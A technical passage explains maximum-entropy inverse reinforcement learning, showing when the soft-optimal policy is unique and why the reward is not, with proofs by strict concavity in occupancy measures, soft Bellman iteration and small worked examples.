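# Uniqueness in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: when the policy is unique and when the reward is

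## The inverse problem and what could be unique in it

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring, from a record of someone's behaviour, what reward they are acting to obtain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. The inverse problem matters when the reward is hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of walking and driving, which people do easily even though they would struggle to put the goals into a formula. Economists study nearly the same problem under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that in each, it is still a difficulty that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

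Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrator as maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness in their choices. With this bonus, each reward has exactly one best policy, but different rewards can still lead to the same policy.

### Decision processes, policies and occupancy

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, a rule for choosing the starting state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor gamma, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. Unless stated otherwise, the sets of states and actions are finite, gamma is below 1, the observer knows the transition law, and logarithms are natural.

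A policy, written pi(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the process has the discounted return

r(s_0, a_0) + gamma r(s_1, a_1) + gamma^2 r(s_2, a_2) + ...

and an ordinary optimal policy makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible.

An example with two states, X and Y, illustrates the definitions. From either state, action x always leads to X and action y always leads to Y. The process starts in Y, and gamma is 1/2. The reward is 2 log 3 (about 2.197) for each step spent in X and 0 for each step spent in Y, whichever action the agent takes.

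The occupancy measure, mu(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts for gamma^t. In the two-state example, a policy that chooses x with probability 3/4 everywhere is in X with probability 3/4 at every step after the first, so its discounted visits to X total 3/4 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 3/4. Its discounted visits to Y total 5/4, with 1 from the first step and 1/4 from later steps. The sum is 2, as it must be for any policy, because the weights sum to 1/(1 − gamma). Visits can also be split by action, so that mu(Y, x) = 5/4 × 3/4 = 15/16. Expected return is the sum of mu(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, here 3/4 × 2.197, or about 1.648.

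The observer often works with a list of measurements phi(s, a), called features, rather than a free reward number for every state and action. A feature might be the length of a road segment or whether a turn is a left turn. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals of these measurements. If the reward is a weighted sum of features with reward weights theta, the expected return is the same weighted sum of the feature expectations.

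### The entropy bonus

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p_1, p_2, ..., it is minus the sum of p_i log p_i. With k possible outcomes, it ranges from 0, when one outcome is certain, to log k, when all are equally likely. The causal entropy of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices, each conditioned only on what the agent knows when choosing.

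The soft-optimal policy maximises expected discounted reward plus lambda times causal entropy, where lambda is the temperature. A high temperature flattens the choice probabilities towards an even split, and as lambda goes to 0 the problem turns back into the ordinary one. At temperature 1, the soft-optimal policy in the two-state example takes x with probability 3/4 in both states. A comparison with two simpler policies shows what it gains:

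| Policy in both states | Expected return | Causal entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always x | 2.197 | 0 | 2.197 |
| x or y with equal probability | 1.099 | 1.386 | 2.485 |
| x with probability 3/4 | 1.648 | 1.125 | 2.773 |

### What goes wrong without entropy

Suppose the demonstrator maximises reward alone. If the reward is the same everywhere, every policy earns the same return and is therefore optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with the observation that the problem is ill-posed. They add another uninformative solution, which gives a positive reward for the observed action in each state and zero for any other action. The positive reward should be the same in every state, because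 otherwise a large reward in one state could make it worth deviating from the observed action in another. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing, from the large set of rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They offered this as a heuristic, and the data do not show that the demonstrator had the reward it selects.

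A second defect lies in the direction from reward to policy. For a typical reward, as Rawat and Rust point out, a single action is best in each state, so the optimal policy is deterministic. A policy that mixes actions can be optimal only where those actions tie exactly, and then every other mix of them is optimal too. An observer who sees a commuter take the bridge three days in four must then conclude that the bridge and tunnel are worth exactly the same, and learns nothing more about the reward from how often the commuter takes each.

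An entropy bonus changes this in the two-state example. Without the bonus, any positive reward in X, however small, makes "always x" the optimal policy, so an observer learns only that X is better than Y. With the bonus, the odds of x against y are 3 to 1 at a reward of 2 log 3 and 9 to 1 at twice that reward, so the choice frequencies also give information about the reward's magnitude. A constant reward also no longer explains every policy, because its only soft-optimal policy is the even split.

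### From feature matching to maximum causal entropy

The maximum-entropy method grew out of work on imitating an expert without first identifying a reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng treated the expert's reward as a linear combination of known features. An imitator whose feature expectations equal the expert's then earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

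But many policies can pass that test. Suppose the two-state example has a single feature, equal to 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, which has a feature expectation of 3/4. A policy that takes x with probability 3/5 in Y and never leaves X also has a feature expectation of 3/4. So does a policy that always moves from Y to X but takes x with probability 1/3 in X. These policies behave quite differently, but feature matching alone gives no reason to choose one over another.

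In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among the distributions over whole paths that satisfy the constraints. The principle selects the most spread-out distribution, because any other would add a preference that the data don't support. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely. Deterministic transitions suited their application, which was modelling the routes of taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. Their model had over 300,000 road segments as states, and they fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys.

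Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, gave the problem the form it has kept. In the discounted version that Gleave and Toyer use, it reads:

- maximise, over policies, the causal entropy;
- subject to the policy's feature expectations being equal to the demonstrator's.

The transition law stays fixed, so the action probabilities are the only unknowns. In the two-state example, the solution is the policy that takes x with probability 3/4 everywhere. Its causal entropy is about 1.125, compared with about 0.841 and 0.477 for the two alternative policies above. The problem is stated without reward weights, which appear only when one solves it, as the multipliers on the feature constraints. Ziebart and colleagues also gave a reason to want this policy that does not depend on rewards. If an adversary may choose any true behaviour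 consistent with the constraints, predictions from the maximum-causal-entropy policy have the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss.

### Why the entropy has to be causal

The 2010 formulation differs from the 2008 one in how it handles random transitions. An agent choosing an action does not know how later chance events will turn out, so a model of its choices should not use that information. Ordinary conditional entropy does use it, because it measures the uncertainty about the actions given the complete sequence of states. In the two-state example, the next state reveals the action, so this conditional entropy is zero for every policy, even a random one.

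Maximising the entropy of the whole trajectory, states and actions together, has a different problem. Gleave and Toyer split this entropy into causal entropy, which measures randomness in the agent's own choices, and the entropy of the state transitions. An agent that maximises the sum earns a bonus for picking actions merely because their outcomes are uncertain.

For random transitions, the 2008 paper gave a tractable approximation that weights each path by the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its reward. Ziebart and colleagues stated that this approximation assumes randomness in the transitions has only a limited effect on behaviour. To show what happens when the assumption fails, Gleave and Toyer use an example called RiskyPath, which they simplified from Ziebart's 2010 thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*.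 An agent can reach a goal by a sure route of two steps, or it can try a shortcut that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100.

Suppose each reward arrives with the step that enters the state, the halfway point of the sure route is worth nothing, and gamma is 0.2. The sure route then returns 0.2. The shortcut returns 1 or −100 with equal chances, an average of −49.5, so no sensible agent would try it. The path-based formula gives the sure route a weight of exp(0.2), about 1.22, and the lucky shortcut a weight of half of exp(1), about 1.36. The unlucky shortcut gets half of exp(−100), which is practically zero. After normalisation, 53% of journeys are lucky shortcuts and almost none are unlucky ones. No policy can produce this split, because half of all attempts at the shortcut go wrong. In effect, the formula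 lets the agent choose the lucky outcome, with log 2 subtracted from its return. A larger discount factor reduces the error but does not remove it. At gamma = 0.9 the sure route gets the larger share, but lucky shortcuts still make up 36% of journeys.

The causal model compares the averages, −49.5 against 0.2, and gives the shortcut a probability of less than one in 10^21.

When transitions are deterministic, the transition entropy is zero and the two entropies are equal. If the starting state is also fixed, the causal model reproduces the 2008 path formula. When gamma is below 1, however, the formula in Gleave and Toyer's derivation describes a discounted likelihood, in which the probability of the action at step t is raised to the power gamma^t. This is not in general a normalised distribution over paths. The two-state example has deterministic transitions and a fixed start, so the choice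 between the two entropies makes no difference there.

### Three claims of uniqueness

Someone who says that a maximum-entropy solution is unique may mean any of three things, and they have different answers.

For a given reward and any temperature lambda above zero, exactly one policy is optimal from every state. If two different ways of mixing the actions in some state were both optimal, their average would be better than either, because it would earn the average of their expected rewards from there on and have more than the average of their entropies. The optimal policy has an explicit softmax form, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value divided by lambda. If the policy only has to be optimal from a given starting state, its behaviour in states that the process can never reach is arbitrary.

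Given the feature expectations, the policy is unique on the states that it visits, provided that some policy can meet the constraints. The proof uses the strict concavity of causal entropy in a suitable set of variables. Gleave and Toyer note that the problem is not in general convex when written in terms of the action probabilities themselves. The two-state example shows why both qualifications on uniqueness are needed. Discounted visits to X cannot exceed 1, the value for "always x", so a target of 1.5 has no solution. A target of 0 has a solution, which is to take y in Y for ever, but the process then never enters X, so the constraints do not determine what the agent would do there. Unreachable targets can arise in practice when someone averages features over a few demonstrations in a random environment. Ziebart and colleagues suggest letting the constraints hold within a small margin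 instead of exactly.

A policy usually doesn't determine a unique reward, even if the observer knows the policy, the transition law, the discount factor and the temperature perfectly. Cao and colleagues make this plausible by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers, but a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent ones, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, or two in the two-state example.

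Another reward in this environment gives log 3 for taking action x and 0 for taking y, whether the agent is in X or Y. Its soft-optimal policy again takes x with probability 3/4 in both states, so no number of demonstrations from this environment could distinguish it from a reward of 2 log 3 for being in X. If the environment were changed so that x led to Y and y led to X, an agent rewarded for being in X would switch to taking y with probability 3/4, while an agent rewarded for taking x would still take x with probability 3/4.

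## Proving the policy unique by strict concavity

A strictly concave function cannot have two maxima on a convex set, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The midpoint of two maxima would also lie in the set, and strict concavity would give it a higher value than either. To prove that a soft-optimal policy is unique, it is enough to find variables that range over a convex set and in which the objective is strictly concave. The objective need not be concave in the action probabilities, though they seem the natural choice.

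### Why action probabilities do not work

Consider an agent that makes at most two choices. First it either continues, with probability p, or stops, for a reward of 0. If it continues, it takes an action worth 3 with probability q and otherwise an action worth 0. At temperature 1 and without discounting, expected reward plus entropy comes to

J(p, q) = h(p) + p (h(q) + 3q),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice. The policy (0.1, 0.2) scores 0.435 and the policy (0.5, 0.8) scores 2.143, an average of 1.289. Their midpoint, (0.3, 0.5), scores only 1.269. A concave function would score at least 1.289 there, so J is not concave.

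J is not concave in p and q because it contains the product pq, the probability of collecting the 3. If one of two policies is more likely both to reach the choice with the valuable action and to take that action, averaging their p and q separately loses this link. J still has a single maximum, about 3.095 at p = 0.955 and q = 0.953. The best q is the same for every positive p, and given that q, there is one best p. So the policy is unique here even without concavity in p and q.

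Feature constraints have the same problem. Suppose the agent must collect the 3 with probability 0.16. The policies (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) both do so, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), collects it with probability 0.25. The set of policies that match the target is therefore not convex, consistent with Gleave and Toyer's remark that the feature-matching problem is not in general convex in these variables.

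Ziebart and colleagues nevertheless presented the problem as convex in 2010. The two statements are compatible because the 2010 paper used different variables, called causally conditioned probabilities. Each complete sequence of states and actions has one such variable, the product of its action probabilities, each conditioned only on what has happened so far. The two-choice problem has three of these products: 1 − p for stopping, pq for continuing to the valuable action, and p(1 − q) for continuing to the worthless one. J, which is the entropy of these three numbers plus 3pq, is strictly concave in them. The constraint pq = 0.16 fixes the second.

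An infinite horizon allows infinitely many sequences, so the method needs a more compact set of variables. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework for Forward RL* (2024) credits Zhou, Bloem and Bambos (2018) with making the infinite-horizon problem convex by writing it in terms of occupancy measures.

### Occupancy measures as the variables

Write mu(s) for the total of mu(s, a) over actions, nu(s) for the probability that the process starts in s, and P(s|s', a') for the probability of moving to s after taking a' in s'. Every occupancy measure is non-negative and satisfies one flow equation for each state s:

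mu(s) = nu(s) + gamma × (sum over all s' and a' of P(s|s', a') mu(s', a')).

Visits to s come either from starting there or from arriving there one step after some other visit, which is why the sum carries a factor of gamma. In the two-state example, the equations are

mu(X) = 1/2 × (mu(X, x) + mu(Y, x))

mu(Y) = 1 + 1/2 × (mu(X, y) + mu(Y, y)).

The soft-optimal policy satisfies both, with mu(X, x) = 9/16, mu(X, y) = 3/16, mu(Y, x) = 15/16 and mu(Y, y) = 5/16. All the conditions are linear, so the solutions form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

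A solution mu defines a policy pi(a|s) = mu(s, a)/mu(s) wherever mu(s) is positive. We still have to check that mu is the occupancy measure of pi. Replacing mu(s', a') by mu(s') pi(a'|s') turns the flow equations into a linear system for the state totals alone, which has exactly one solution because gamma is below 1. Both mu(s) and the policy's actual visit totals solve this system, so they are equal. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, take this result from Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) and describe it as a one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures.

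Expected return is linear in mu, as is every feature expectation. Causal entropy becomes

H(mu) = − (sum over all s and a of mu(s, a) log(mu(s, a)/mu(s))),

where 0 log 0 counts as 0. This is the entropy of the action choice in each state, multiplied by the visits to that state. For the soft-optimal policy in the two-state example, it is 2 visits times 0.562, or the 1.125 found earlier. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the resulting problem as a linear program with an added conditional-entropy term.

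Averaging works in the new variables. In the two-choice problem, the policies (0.1, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8) reach the later choice with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, and collect the reward of 3 with probabilities 0.02 and 0.40. The two averages are 0.3 and 0.21, respectively. The averaged measure belongs to the policy with p = 0.3 and q = 0.21/0.3 = 0.7, which scores 1.424, above the original policies' average score of 1.289.

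### Concavity from the log-sum inequality

The log-sum inequality states that for non-negative a1 and a2 and positive b1 and b2,

a1 log(a1/b1) + a2 log(a2/b2) ≥ (a1 + a2) log((a1 + a2)/(b1 + b2)),

with equality exactly when a1/b1 = a2/b2.

Take two occupancy measures, mu1 and mu2, and a weight w strictly between 0 and 1. For each state and action, set

- a1 = w mu1(s, a) and b1 = w mu1(s);
- a2 = (1 − w) mu2(s, a) and b2 = (1 − w) mu2(s).

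The weights cancel inside the logarithms on the left. Reversing the signs and adding up over all states and actions gives

H(w mu1 + (1 − w) mu2) ≥ w H(mu1) + (1 − w) H(mu2),

so H is concave. If only one of the measures visits a state, the other contributes nothing there, and the two sides agree for that state whatever the policies do.

### Strictness from the flow equations

The entropy formula alone is not strictly concave. Multiplying every entry of mu by a positive constant leaves the ratios mu(s, a)/mu(s) unchanged and multiplies H by the same constant, so H is linear along any ray from zero. Fixing the total number of visits does not make H strictly concave either. In the two-state example, suppose the agent takes x with probability 3/4 in every state. Starting in Y, it makes 3/4 of a visit to X and 5/4 to Y. Starting in X, it makes 7/4 visits to X and 1/4 to Y. Both measures, and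 every mixture of them, have a total of 2 and an entropy of 1.125. The flow equations exclude the second measure because, in this problem, they require the process to start in Y.

Now suppose that mu1 and mu2 both satisfy the flow equations with the same start distribution, and that the concavity inequality holds with equality. The equality condition for the log-sum inequality then implies that the two policies have the same action probabilities in every state to which both measures give positive weight. These states include every possible starting state, so the two processes have the same distribution over states after one step. Both measures also give positive weight to every state that can occur at that step, so the same argument applies to every later step. The two processes therefore have the same distribution at every step, and mu1 = mu2. Hence the inequality is strict whenever the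 two occupancy measures differ.

### One optimum for each problem

When the reward is known, the objective is a linear function of mu plus lambda times H(mu). For any positive lambda, the objective is strictly concave, so at most one occupancy measure maximizes it. At least one does, because the objective is continuous and the set of occupancy measures is closed and bounded, with visits always totalling 1/(1 − gamma). The optimal occupancy measure is therefore unique.

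When the feature expectations are known instead, matching them adds linear equations to the flow equations. The remaining set is still convex, closed and bounded, so if it contains any measure, exactly one has the greatest causal entropy. The same holds if the features only have to match within a margin, or if the agent must keep some expected cost within a limit, since both conditions are linear inequalities. The argument does not involve reward weights, so it doesn't show whether finite weights exist that produce the optimal policy.

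In both problems, dividing by mu(s) turns the unique measure into a unique policy on the states it visits.

Allowing policies with memory adds no further optimum. Such a policy may choose differently on different visits to the same state. Averaging its action probabilities in each state, weighted by discounted visits, gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure and therefore the same return. The memoryless policy's entropy is at least as high, because entropy is strictly concave, and it is higher unless the action probabilities in each state never varied. With a finite horizon, though, the best action usually depends on the time left. The same proof covers this case, which Gleave and Toyer treat, if the time step is made part of the state. The proof then works even with gamma equal to 1, because no state can recur.

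### Checking the published proofs

Ho and Ermon prove strict concavity with the log-sum inequality. Their result is correct for occupancy measures, but the last steps of the proof have two small gaps. They say that equality holds only if the two policies are equal, then use the one-to-one correspondence between policies and measures to conclude that the measures are equal too. Equality still allows the policies to differ in any state visited under only one of the measures, and the correspondence is not one-to-one when a policy leaves some state unvisited. The step-by-step argument from the start distribution closes both gaps.

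Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove concavity by a different route. They compute how far the negative entropy at mu lies above its tangent at another measure, mu'. The gap is

sum over s of mu(s) × KL(pi(·|s), pi'(·|s)),

where pi and pi' are the policies belonging to mu and mu', and KL is relative entropy, the sum of p log(p/q) over actions. Relative entropy is never negative, so the negative entropy lies on or above all its tangents, which makes it convex. Neu and colleagues go on to speak of the unique optimal solution without proving separately that the convexity is strict. In the discounted problem the missing step is short. A gap of zero means that the policies agree wherever mu visits, and the common start distribution then makes the measures equal.

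Their formula also gives the loss from using pi instead of the soft-optimal policy. When the process can reach every state, this loss is exactly lambda times this gap, with the soft-optimal policy in the place of pi'. In the two-state example, "always x" has a relative entropy of log(4/3), or 0.288, in each state. Over two visits this adds up to 0.575, the difference between its score of 2.197 and the best possible score of 2.773. Because each state counts in proportion to its visits, a policy can differ greatly from the optimum in a rarely visited state and lose almost nothing.

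Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the strictness result beyond entropy, but a claim in their proof is too broad. They conclude that the inequality is strict for any two different non-negative vectors, whether or not the vectors satisfy the flow equations. A measure and its double are a counterexample. Their theorem on the unique optimum still holds because it concerns only measures that satisfy the equations. This distinction also settles a disagreement with Jeon and colleagues' *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute to that paper the remark that strict convexity in the policy does not always carry over to the occupancy measure, and reject it. The remark is correct for non-negative vectors in general but not for the occupancy measures of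 a single discounted problem.

### Where the proof stops

If a state s is never visited, mu(s) = 0 and the division that recovers the policy becomes 0/0. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assign equal probabilities to the actions in such states and say that the choice is arbitrary. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) avoids the problem by stating the one-to-one correspondence only for policies that give every action a positive probability. This ensures that mu(s) is positive everywhere, as long as the process can reach every state.

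When the reward is known and finite and the temperature is positive, the optimal policy gives every action positive probability in every state it visits. Moving a small probability e onto an unused action adds entropy of order −e log e and lowers the return by at most an amount proportional to e, so the move improves the objective when e is small enough. The optimal policy therefore visits every reachable state, and only its actions in unreachable states remain undetermined. If the policy must be optimal from every state, dynamic programming determines those actions too.

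In the feature-matching problem, the constraints can rule out an action, as the earlier target of zero visits to X did, and so leave the policy undetermined in a state that the process could otherwise have reached.

At zero temperature the entropy term disappears and the objective is linear, so it can take its maximum along a whole edge or face of the set or, if the reward is constant, everywhere on it. As the temperature falls towards zero, however, the soft-optimal measure converges to just one of the tied measures. Let mu0 be any measure with the highest possible return. At temperature lambda, the soft-optimal measure has no higher a return than mu0 but at least as high an objective value, so its entropy must be at least that of mu0. Its limit is therefore the return-maximising measure with the greatest entropy, which is unique by strict concavity. A demonstrator whose temperature is exactly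 zero has no reason to follow the corresponding policy over any other return-maximising one.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the optimum is unique at zero temperature but no reward alone can enforce it. An agent in a single state has two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, and may take the better one at most three-quarters of the time. Its only optimal policy takes the better action with probability exactly 3/4. The usual way to replace such a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the agent takes the action. Here the right penalty is 1, but that makes the two actions equally good, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit. With entropy at temperature 1/2, the limit still binds, but the right penalty is about 0.45. The better action keeps an advantage of 0.55, which makes the 3/4 policy the only optimum even without the limit.

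**Average reward with several closed classes.** When a problem uses the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted total, the measure gives the long-run fraction of time spent on each state and action. The flow equations then require only that the flow into each state equals the flow out, and they no longer include the start distribution. Suppose there are two states, A and B, which the process can never leave, with two actions in each and no reward. Choosing each action with equal probability gives an entropy of log 2 per step, however the measure divides its weight between A and B, so infinitely many measures are optimal. If the reward is instead 1 per step in A and 0 in B, the optimal measure puts all its weight on A, even if the agent starts in B and can never reach A.

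Neu and colleagues, who work mainly with average reward, rule this out by assuming that every memoryless policy has exactly one long-run distribution over states. This assumption plays the same role as the start distribution in the discounted proof. If two measures give equality in the log-sum inequality, they have the same action probabilities in every state that both visit, so a single policy can generate both. Each measure is then a long-run distribution of that policy, so by the assumption the two are the same. The policy remains arbitrary in transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good.

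Another solution is to fix the state distribution. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) does this for mean-field games, which model a very large population in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. The state distribution has to equal the expert's, so each mu(s) in the entropy formula is a known constant. The formula is then strictly concave even without the flow equations, and the fixed distribution also determines how the weight divides between states like A and B.

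### Bonuses other than entropy

Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019), in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the entropy bonus with a general penalty on the action probabilities in each state. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) describes this penalty as strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere. Strict convexity is enough to make the policy unique. Averaging two occupancy measures also averages their action probabilities in each state, weighted by each policy's visits to that state. Strict convexity makes the penalty on this average smaller than the same weighted average of the two penalties, unless the policies agree in that state. The rest of the proof is as before. The argument covers, for example, a relative-entropy penalty for departing from a reference policy.

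Replacing ordinary entropy with Tsallis entropy can change which states the optimal policy visits. Tsallis entropy, in the form used here, is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the squared action probabilities. Unlike ordinary entropy, it does not have an infinite slope at probability zero, so the optimal policy may drop an action. With two actions and a temperature of 1, an action with a long-run advantage of d has probability (1 + d)/2, up to a maximum of 1. In the two-state example, x has an advantage of log 3, or about 1.099, in both states, so the agent takes x with probability 3/4 under ordinary entropy and with probability 1 under Tsallis entropy.

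If the process starts in X instead of Y, the Tsallis agent never leaves X, although it could reach Y at any time by taking y. The optimal occupancy measure is still unique, but it has no visits to Y, so it does not determine what the agent would do there. The uniqueness proof therefore still holds when such a bonus replaces entropy, but the occupancy measure may not determine the policy in every reachable state.

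The bonus can also be the ordinary entropy of the occupancy measure mu, the sum of −mu(s, a) log mu(s, a), which Neu and colleagues consider alongside the conditional version. The ordinary entropy is strictly concave on all non-negative vectors, so uniqueness follows immediately, even for average-reward problems with several closed classes. But it models a different agent, one that also gains from spreading its visits evenly over states. With no reward, the soft-optimal policy in the two-state example splits its choices evenly, whereas an agent with this bonus takes x more than half the time to even out its visits after starting in Y.

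## Computing the policy for a given reward by soft Bellman iteration

Strict concavity in the occupancy measures shows that a known reward has only one soft-optimal policy, and dynamic programming provides a way to compute it. Dynamic programming gives each state a value, which is the largest total of discounted reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect from that state on, and finds these values by repeating a simple update. The same calculation gives a second proof of uniqueness that also covers states the process never visits.

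### A single choice

Suppose an agent chooses once among k actions. Action a is worth q(a), and the agent also receives lambda times the entropy of its choice. If it takes action a with probability p(a), its objective is

sum over a of p(a) q(a) − lambda × (sum over a of p(a) log p(a)).

Now define

F(q) = lambda × log(sum over a of exp(q(a)/lambda))

p_soft(a) = exp((q(a) − F(q))/lambda).

F(q) is the log-sum-exp of the action values, and p_soft is their softmax. Subtracting F(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The definition of p_soft rearranges to q(a) = F(q) + lambda log p_soft(a), and with this substitution the objective becomes

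F(q) − lambda × KL(p, p_soft).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The largest value is therefore F(q), and only the softmax attains it. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same result by showing that the Lagrange conditions for the maximum have a single solution.

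For example, take two actions with values 2.485 and 1.386 at temperature 1. Their exponentials are 12 and 4, so the softmax probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. The best possible score is log 16, or 2.773. Always taking the better action scores 2.485, and an even split scores 2.629.

F(q) is at least the largest q(a) and exceeds it by at most lambda log k, so F(q) converges to the maximum as the temperature lambda falls to zero.

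### The soft Bellman operator

When there are many steps, the worth of an action includes what the agent can collect afterwards. Given a guess V(s') for the value of every state, the action values are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × (sum over s' of P(s'|s, a) V(s')).

The soft Bellman operator, T, treats these as the q(a) of a single choice and returns a new value for each state:

(TV)(s) = lambda × log(sum over a of exp(Q(s, a)/lambda)).

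Ordinary value iteration takes the largest Q(s, a) here. The soft version averages over next states before exponentiating, so a lucky outcome counts only in proportion to its probability. The path-based formula of 2008 exponentiates first, which is why it gave the wrong result for the risky shortcut.

The true values must satisfy V = TV because the agent faces the same kind of choice at every step. We still need to show that this equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates converge to it.

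### Why the updates converge

The formula for T directly implies that T is monotone, meaning that if V(s) ≤ W(s) in every state, then (TV)(s) ≤ (TW)(s) in every state. It also implies that adding a constant c to every value of V adds gamma × c to every value of TV, since a constant added inside the average or the log-sum-exp can be moved outside it.

Let d be the largest difference between V and W in any state. Then V lies between W − d and W + d everywhere. Applying T to all three gives

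TW − gamma × d ≤ TV ≤ TW + gamma × d,

so the largest difference between TV and TW is at most gamma × d. An operator that shrinks every difference by at least a fixed factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on value vectors has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Uniqueness is immediate, because two fixed points a distance d apart would have to satisfy d ≤ gamma × d, which forces d to be zero. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use this argument for a relative-entropy penalty. Nachum and colleagues prove the contraction from the formula for F(q) as a maximum over distributions.

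The contraction alone does not make the policy unique. The ordinary Bellman operator has the same two properties, so it also has a unique fixed point. But as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states, every policy that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal, so there are several optimal policies when actions tie. With entropy, the fixed point determines Q, and each row of Q has only one softmax, so the policy is unique.

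### The algorithm and when to stop

Soft value iteration consists of these steps:

1. Start with any values, for example zero in every state.
2. Compute Q(s, a) for every state and action.
3. Replace each V(s) with the log-sum-exp of Q(s, a) over actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the largest change in any state is small enough.
5. Compute Q once more and take the softmax in each state.

Large exponentials can overflow. At a temperature of 0.01, an action value of 10 requires computing exp(1000), which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend subtracting the largest value before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards, which leaves the result unchanged.

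If the latest update changed no value by more than delta, later updates can change the values by at most gamma × delta, then gamma^2 × delta, and so on. Every value is therefore within

gamma × delta/(1 − gamma)

of the fixed point. Values within epsilon of the fixed point give log probabilities within 2 × gamma × epsilon/lambda of the correct ones, so a low temperature calls for more accurate values. The number of updates depends mainly on the discount factor. To be sure of reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 updates at gamma = 0.5, 66 at 0.9 and 688 at 0.99.

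In the two-state example, the reward does not depend on the action, and the update is

V(X) becomes 2 log 3 + log(exp(V(X)/2) + exp(V(Y)/2))

V(Y) becomes log(exp(V(X)/2) + exp(V(Y)/2)).

Starting from zero gives these values, with the policy in the last column computed from the values in the same row:

| Updates | V(X) | V(Y) | Largest error | Probability of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.970 | 1/2 |
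| 1 | 2.890 | 0.693 | 2.079 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3.930 | 1.733 | 1.040 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 4.450 | 2.253 | 0.520 | 3/4 |
| Limit | 2 log 12 = 4.970 | 2 log 4 = 2.773 | 0 | 3/4 |

V(Y) converges to the best score found earlier, because the process starts at Y. The policy is exact after one update, long before the values are. The policy depends only on the difference between V(X) and V(Y), and one update brings this difference to its correct value, 2 log 3. From then on, both values are too low by the same amount.

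This suggests a stopping rule that uses the spread of the changes as well as their size. If the latest update raised every value by at least m and at most M, the fixed point lies between V + gamma × m/(1 − gamma) and V + gamma × M/(1 − gamma). This follows from the same two properties of T, which ensure that each later update raises the values by at least gamma times the previous minimum increase and at most gamma times the previous maximum. In the example, the second update raises both values by 1.040, so the two bounds coincide. Since gamma = 1/2, adding 1.040 to the values in that row gives the exact limits. Someone who only needs the policy can stop as soon as M − m is small, because the error in any log probability is at most gamma^2 × (M − m)/(lambda × (1 − gamma)).

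### What any other policy loses

Let V_soft be the fixed point of T and pi_soft the policy that takes its softmax in every state. To compare pi_soft with some other policy pi, define an operator that follows pi for one step:

(T_pi V)(s) = sum over a of pi(a|s) × (Q(s, a) − lambda log pi(a|s)).

The soft Bellman operator for a fixed policy pi is also a contraction, and its fixed point V_pi is the expected discounted reward plus entropy bonus that pi earns from each state. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) states this result for other regularisers as well.

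The result for a single choice gives, in every state,

V_soft(s) = (T_pi V_soft)(s) + lambda × KL(pi(·|s), pi_soft(·|s)).

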